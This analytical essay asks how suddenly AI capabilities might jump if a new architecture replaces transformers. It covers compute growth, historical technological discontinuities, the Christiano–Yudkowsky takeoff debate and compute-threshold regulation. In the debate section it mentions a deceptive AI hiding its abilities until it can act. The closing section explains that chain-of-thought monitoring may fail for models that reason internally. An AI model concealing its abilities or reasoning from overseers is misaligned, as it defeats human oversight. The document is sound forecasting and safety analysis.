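How soon AGI arrives and how suddenly are separate questions. Suppose that on current trends some ability is six years away, and that in two years researchers find a new architecture worth three years of progress. If the whole gain comes at once, the ability arrives three years from now. If developers need two years to get the full benefit, progress during that time runs at two and a half times its usual speed, and the ability arrives 3.6 years from now. The dates differ by only about seven months, but in the first case the world has to adjust to three years of progress at once.

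### The size of a jump

Training compute offers a rough yardstick. If it normally grows by a factor of $g$ a year, a new method that suddenly makes training $G$ times as efficient is worth

$$\text{years of growth}=\frac{\ln G}{\ln g}$$

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth for frontier language models at 5-fold a year since 2020. Effective compute, which also counts better methods, grew 10.7-fold a year in the data John Crox used to check Cotra's forecast.

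| Sudden gain | Years of growth at 4.1× a year | At 5× | At 10.7× | Fall in reducible prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30% |
| 77× | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 49% |
| 1,000× | 4.9 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 65% |

The last column applies Hoffmann's scaling law to the part of the error that training can remove. The transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM at 2017 compute levels is 77, so a sudden advance of the same size would equal about two to three years of progress.

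The same gain equals more years of ordinary progress when the ordinary trend is slower. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, and training compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever. If it slowed to that rate, a 77-fold gain would equal 4.7 years of growth in training compute.

### Why equal compute may not mean equal ability

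These figures treat a better method as equivalent to more compute. The move to reasoning models shows how rough that approximation is. By one estimate, the move was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or 1.6 years of growth at 4.1-fold a year. But the gap between GPT-4o and o1 on Epoch AI's index was equal to about two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace.

Smooth growth in a system can also have very uneven effects. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

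A new architecture might also do something that the old one can't do with any amount of compute. If Patel is right that LLMs can't learn a job the way an employee does, and no amount of compute would fix this, then no finite efficiency gain can express the advantage of an architecture that can. That architecture might be only slightly better at predicting text. Another new design could predict text far more efficiently and still have the same weakness, in which case a 77-fold gain might disappoint people who expected three years of progress in everything.

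### Three routes to a jump

Developers could immediately apply a better method to computers they already have, provided it ran well on existing chips. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At 40% of their peak speed, that many H100s could perform $10^{27}$ FLOP in about 19 days. A laboratory that found a method ten times as efficient could therefore do the equivalent of a $10^{28}$ FLOP run without building anything. A developer outside the top laboratories might also be able to do this, since Epoch AI finds that those laboratories don't use most of the world's AI compute, though their share may rise a lot within a few years.

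Byrnes's theory implies an extreme jump. If training AGI takes about $10^{22}$ FLOP, a company that already does runs of $10^{26}$ has 10,000 times the compute it needs. It could use the surplus for larger or faster systems. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects enough chips to exist to run hundreds of millions of AGIs that think at human speed almost as soon as anyone can build one.

Or the method's advantage could grow with scale, so that a late discovery brings a larger gain. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew roughly as $C^{0.28}$. Suppose a new design had the same kind of advantage over the transformer and would be worth a factor of 3 today. After five more years of 4.1-fold growth in compute, it would be worth

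$$3\times(4.1^5)^{0.28}\approx22$$

Forethought, a research organisation, applies this reasoning to a world in which nobody had found the transformer by 2026. Discovering it then might bring a gain of about 1,000, and even a very badly built version might bring 100.

Small experiments can hide an advantage that grows with scale, so researchers can overlook it for a long time. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the amount of memory that attention needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had plenty of memory, so the benefit wasn't obvious. As models grew, memory became scarce, and developers adopted it in several large ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that a laboratory that tests at small scale first would discard some methods that are worse than existing ones at that scale but better at large scale.

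The remaining way capabilities could jump is through a method that needs little further research once it starts to work. Byrnes estimates that this research would take 0 to 30 person-years, and he expects it to be finished within zero to two years. Sixty researchers could do 30 person-years of work in six months. He doesn't rule out that a single training run could turn a system nobody would call AGI into a superintelligence.

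Many people expect a jump because AI will improve AI, but Byrnes's version doesn't need this. He uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement}=\frac{\text{effort applied to improving the system}}{\text{difficulty of improving it}}$$

Forecasters who expect LLMs to take off quickly usually think the difficulty will keep rising but AI researchers will make the effort rise faster. Byrnes thinks the difficulty would be low for a brain-like system, so an ordinary amount of effort would be enough. His view depends almost entirely on his claim that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and the evidence for that claim is weak.

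### Why progress might stay smooth

Suppose two methods improve steadily with compute, and developers always use whichever is better. Progress then speeds up when the newer method overtakes the older one, but it doesn't jump, because the two are equally good at that point. Progress would jump only if developers switched much later, when the new method was already far ahead.

There are good reasons to think large laboratories would notice a better architecture. Tom Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson partly agrees, but notes that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a lot of compute by the standards of a few years ago, and probably enough to reveal many advantages that grow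 with scale, which a university group might well miss.

New methods also start out poorly tuned. Engineers have to find good settings, adapt the software and learn how to split a compute budget between model size and data. For transformers, working out that split took five years, and an earlier answer from 2020 turned out to be wrong. The old method has already had years of tuning, so a successor may only match it at first. The gain would then come gradually as engineers learn to use the new design.

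In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects that if LLMs stall, a replacement will start from the level they reached and most likely continue "at the same rate". The starting point seems plausible, since a company won't adopt a design worse than what it sells. The rate is a guess, because a method that overcomes whatever stopped the last one might well improve faster, as reasoning models did.

The record of reasoning models fits a faster rate of progress better than a one-time jump. Epoch AI estimates that around the time they appeared, progress sped up by 90% on its own index and by 40% on METR's measure of how long a task models can complete. It found no acceleration on the fourth measure it checked, which is based on a coding test called WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused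 on. A year of earlier data may also be too little to detect a change. A successor to the transformer could be similarly uneven, with fast progress at some kinds of work and none at others.

### The transformer from 2017 to 2022

The transformer is the obvious test case because it is the most recent new architecture to change the field. The first transformer was a translation system, and ChatGPT came out five years later. In that time, developers built much larger models and learned to train them on human feedback.

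Compute that grows 4.1-fold a year increases about 1,160-fold in five years. If the transformer's 77-fold gain had been spread evenly over the same period, it would have multiplied effective compute by a further 2.4 each year, for total growth of nearly 10-fold a year instead of about 4-fold. That is a large acceleration, and people who followed the research could see it, but most of the public noticed only ChatGPT, which looked much more sudden.

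Ho and colleagues looked for signs that the transformer had caused an unusual burst of progress, followed by a slowdown. They found no clear slowdown, which is also what one would expect if the transformer's advantage kept growing with compute.

A successor would probably spread faster than the transformer did, because the computers for it already exist and thousands of engineers know how to train very large networks, while hardly anyone did in 2017. Tuning a new design and finding good uses for it would still take time, but five years looks more like an upper estimate than a typical one.

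### How often technologies have jumped

Between 2015 and 2020, the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, explosives and chess programs. For each new record, the researchers measured how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

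The researchers found 88 jumps of at least 10 years, 39 of them over 100 years. Many came from records too patchy to give a reliable trend, and only ten events clearly produced a jump of over a century. They had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat the results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. On average, a trend had about one clear, century-sized jump per thousand years.

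AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning, didn't advance the accuracy of image recognition by 10 years' worth of progress at once. No chess program from 1984 to 2018 produced a jump that large in chess either. This is reassuring, but the test is very demanding for a field that moves as fast as AI. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a 10-year jump takes a sudden gain equivalent to about 1.3 million times as much compute. The transformer would fall far short, and a three-year jump wouldn't count either, though it could matter enormously.

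The ten clear cases are more useful for showing how jumps happen. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. A new kind of AI might likewise improve unnoticed until it can use language well enough to compete with LLMs. Someone who tracked both the speed and the range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming, which suggests tracking promising alternatives to LLMs on several measures.

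Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of a jump in capability. By weight, the best earlier explosives were about twice as powerful as TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Grace lists several possible causes: new physics, huge investment, a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material, and the fact that scientists understood the possibility only when it was already worth a vast effort. AI also has huge investment, and if Byrnes is right about an undiscovered algorithm, scientists would again understand the possibility late. But nobody knows whether learning has anything like a critical mass.

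### The debate over takeoff speeds

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who had both spent years on the dangers of advanced AI, argued about how suddenly it would transform the world. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, and he proposed a test. World output now doubles about every 25 years. He predicted that it would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. (He still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff.)

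His main reason is that people can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention slightly earlier, and the worse version is already useful. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before one that is brilliant at it. History mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts found that before world output first doubled within a given period, it seems always to have doubled over a period four times as long, except between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably at some point in the 6,000 years before that.

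Yudkowsky objected that economic output is a poor measure. Regulation might keep useful AI out of the economy for years without stopping a dangerous one, and a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it could act on them. He also thought the underlying progress would be sudden. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and people have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase made a large difference, leading to mathematics and spaceships. He compared AGI to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew because of a better design rather than wings four times as long.

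Christiano answered that chimpanzees were never under much evolutionary pressure to do science or engineering, so a few changes could greatly improve their abilities. Companies, however, do try to make AI useful, and they would make any easy improvement as soon as they could. Similarly, he said computer Go progressed rapidly because few people had invested in Go programs before DeepMind did.

This answer works well for a well-funded industry that knows what to improve. It is weaker for a new architecture, because companies can't make an easy improvement that nobody has thought of, and most of their investment goes into transformers. If a few researchers elsewhere had the key idea, the field might look more like Go before DeepMind. The steady improvement of LLMs since 2021 therefore supports Christiano's account of how an established method develops, but it doesn't settle how a replacement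 would arrive.

### What larger computers might unlock

Anyone who wants to know how fast AI could improve with a fixed supply of chips has to separate better methods from growing compute. Forethought tried to do this in 2026, using estimates from Gundlach and colleagues. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that slower progress came from the transformer. (The latest version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives lower totals, with a doubling time of about 11 months even when compute grows.)

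The straightforward conclusion is that progress on fixed hardware will be slow. That would count against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without new chips. Forethought also draws a less reassuring conclusion from the same evidence.

If new methods help equally at every scale, past discoveries are a fair guide to how much improvement is left. But if their benefit depends on scale, each increase in compute brings a new set of possible improvements. Researchers have searched fairly well for methods that work at $10^{18}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP. No one has trained a model with $10^{32}$ FLOP, so there might be few improvements to find at that scale or a great many. Someone who accepts that past progress depended on compute should therefore lower their estimate of progress at a fixed level of compute, but also be less sure that the estimate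 applies to levels nobody has reached.

All of this concerns prediction error. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards probably depends on scale too, because training has little to reinforce when a model almost never succeeds. No one has measured this cleanly. Some methods get worse with scale. One paper found that filtering training data helps small models, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

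### What this means for forecasts and compute limits

Forecasters who extend a smooth trend should give more probability to dates well before and well after their median date, even if they leave the median unchanged. A new architecture could bring progress forward by several years. But if past gains depended on growing compute, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress from better methods as well as from bigger models. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

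Some proposals for controlling AI rely on the amount of compute a training run uses. One that Forethought discusses would limit all runs to $10^{24}$ FLOP. Its designers assumed that the compute needed for any given ability falls threefold a year, so after five years a run within the limit could produce a model that would take 243 times that much compute today. They therefore wanted to restrict research too. If the compute needed halves only every 13 months, the factor after five years is about 25, and the limit would stay effective much longer without restrictions on research.

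How well the compute limit would work with a new architecture depends on the architecture. If the new method's advantage grew as $C^{0.28}$, holding developers to $10^{24}$ FLOP instead of $10^{27}$ would reduce that advantage about sevenfold, in addition to cutting compute a thousandfold. If Byrnes is right, the limit would be nearly useless, because AGI would need about a hundredth of the compute the limit allows. He expects tens of thousands of people and groups to be able to train such a system. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs help researchers trying to replace LLMs, who can present their work as the safer alternative.

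Forethought is doubtful about the opposite approach, letting training runs grow while slowing the discovery of new methods. As runs grow, a scale-dependent method's advantage becomes so large that even a crude experiment reveals it.

A lower compute threshold isn't an easy fix either, because it would cover many more models. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds far below the frontier, such as $10^{23}$ FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections. Compute thresholds are still useful for today's systems, whose developers need enormous data centres. A regulator would do better to treat them as provisional and add a trigger based on what a model can do.

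### Safety methods that may not carry over

Developers can learn something about a reasoning model's plans by reading its chain of thought, or by having another model read it. They can do this because transformers have to write down intermediate results to solve long problems. A looped model can do more of that work inside the network, where the intermediate results are lists of numbers, and a JEPA planner compares possible futures without describing them in words. Either could be safer in other respects, but developers would learn much less about its plans this way.

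Continual learning would make testing before release less reliable. Today, developers can test a model and assume that its weights will stay the same after release. *Foom & Doom 1* points out that a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later, so safety tests would need repeating. Byrnes is also pessimistic about using such systems for safety research, because he thinks that by the time they could contribute much, they would find it easier to invent superintelligence.

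A fair objection is that nobody can prepare for a design that doesn't exist. Researchers who had tried in 2010 to make large language models safe would probably have wasted most of their effort, and work on hypothetical systems takes time away from the ones people use. Byrnes answers that brains already exist, so researchers can study how the brain's reward signals and social instincts work before anyone builds a brain-like AI. That is reasonable for someone who shares his expectations, but it helps much less if the next architecture is a hybrid with a better memory.

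The objection is weaker against precautions that don't depend on how a system thinks. Developers can restrict what an unfamiliar system can access, protect its weights from theft and scale up training in small steps, testing after each one. They can work out those procedures now using LLMs. They probably can't develop a method for reading the system's thoughts until someone has built the system, and if Byrnes is right about the speed of the last stage, that would leave them at most two years to do it.
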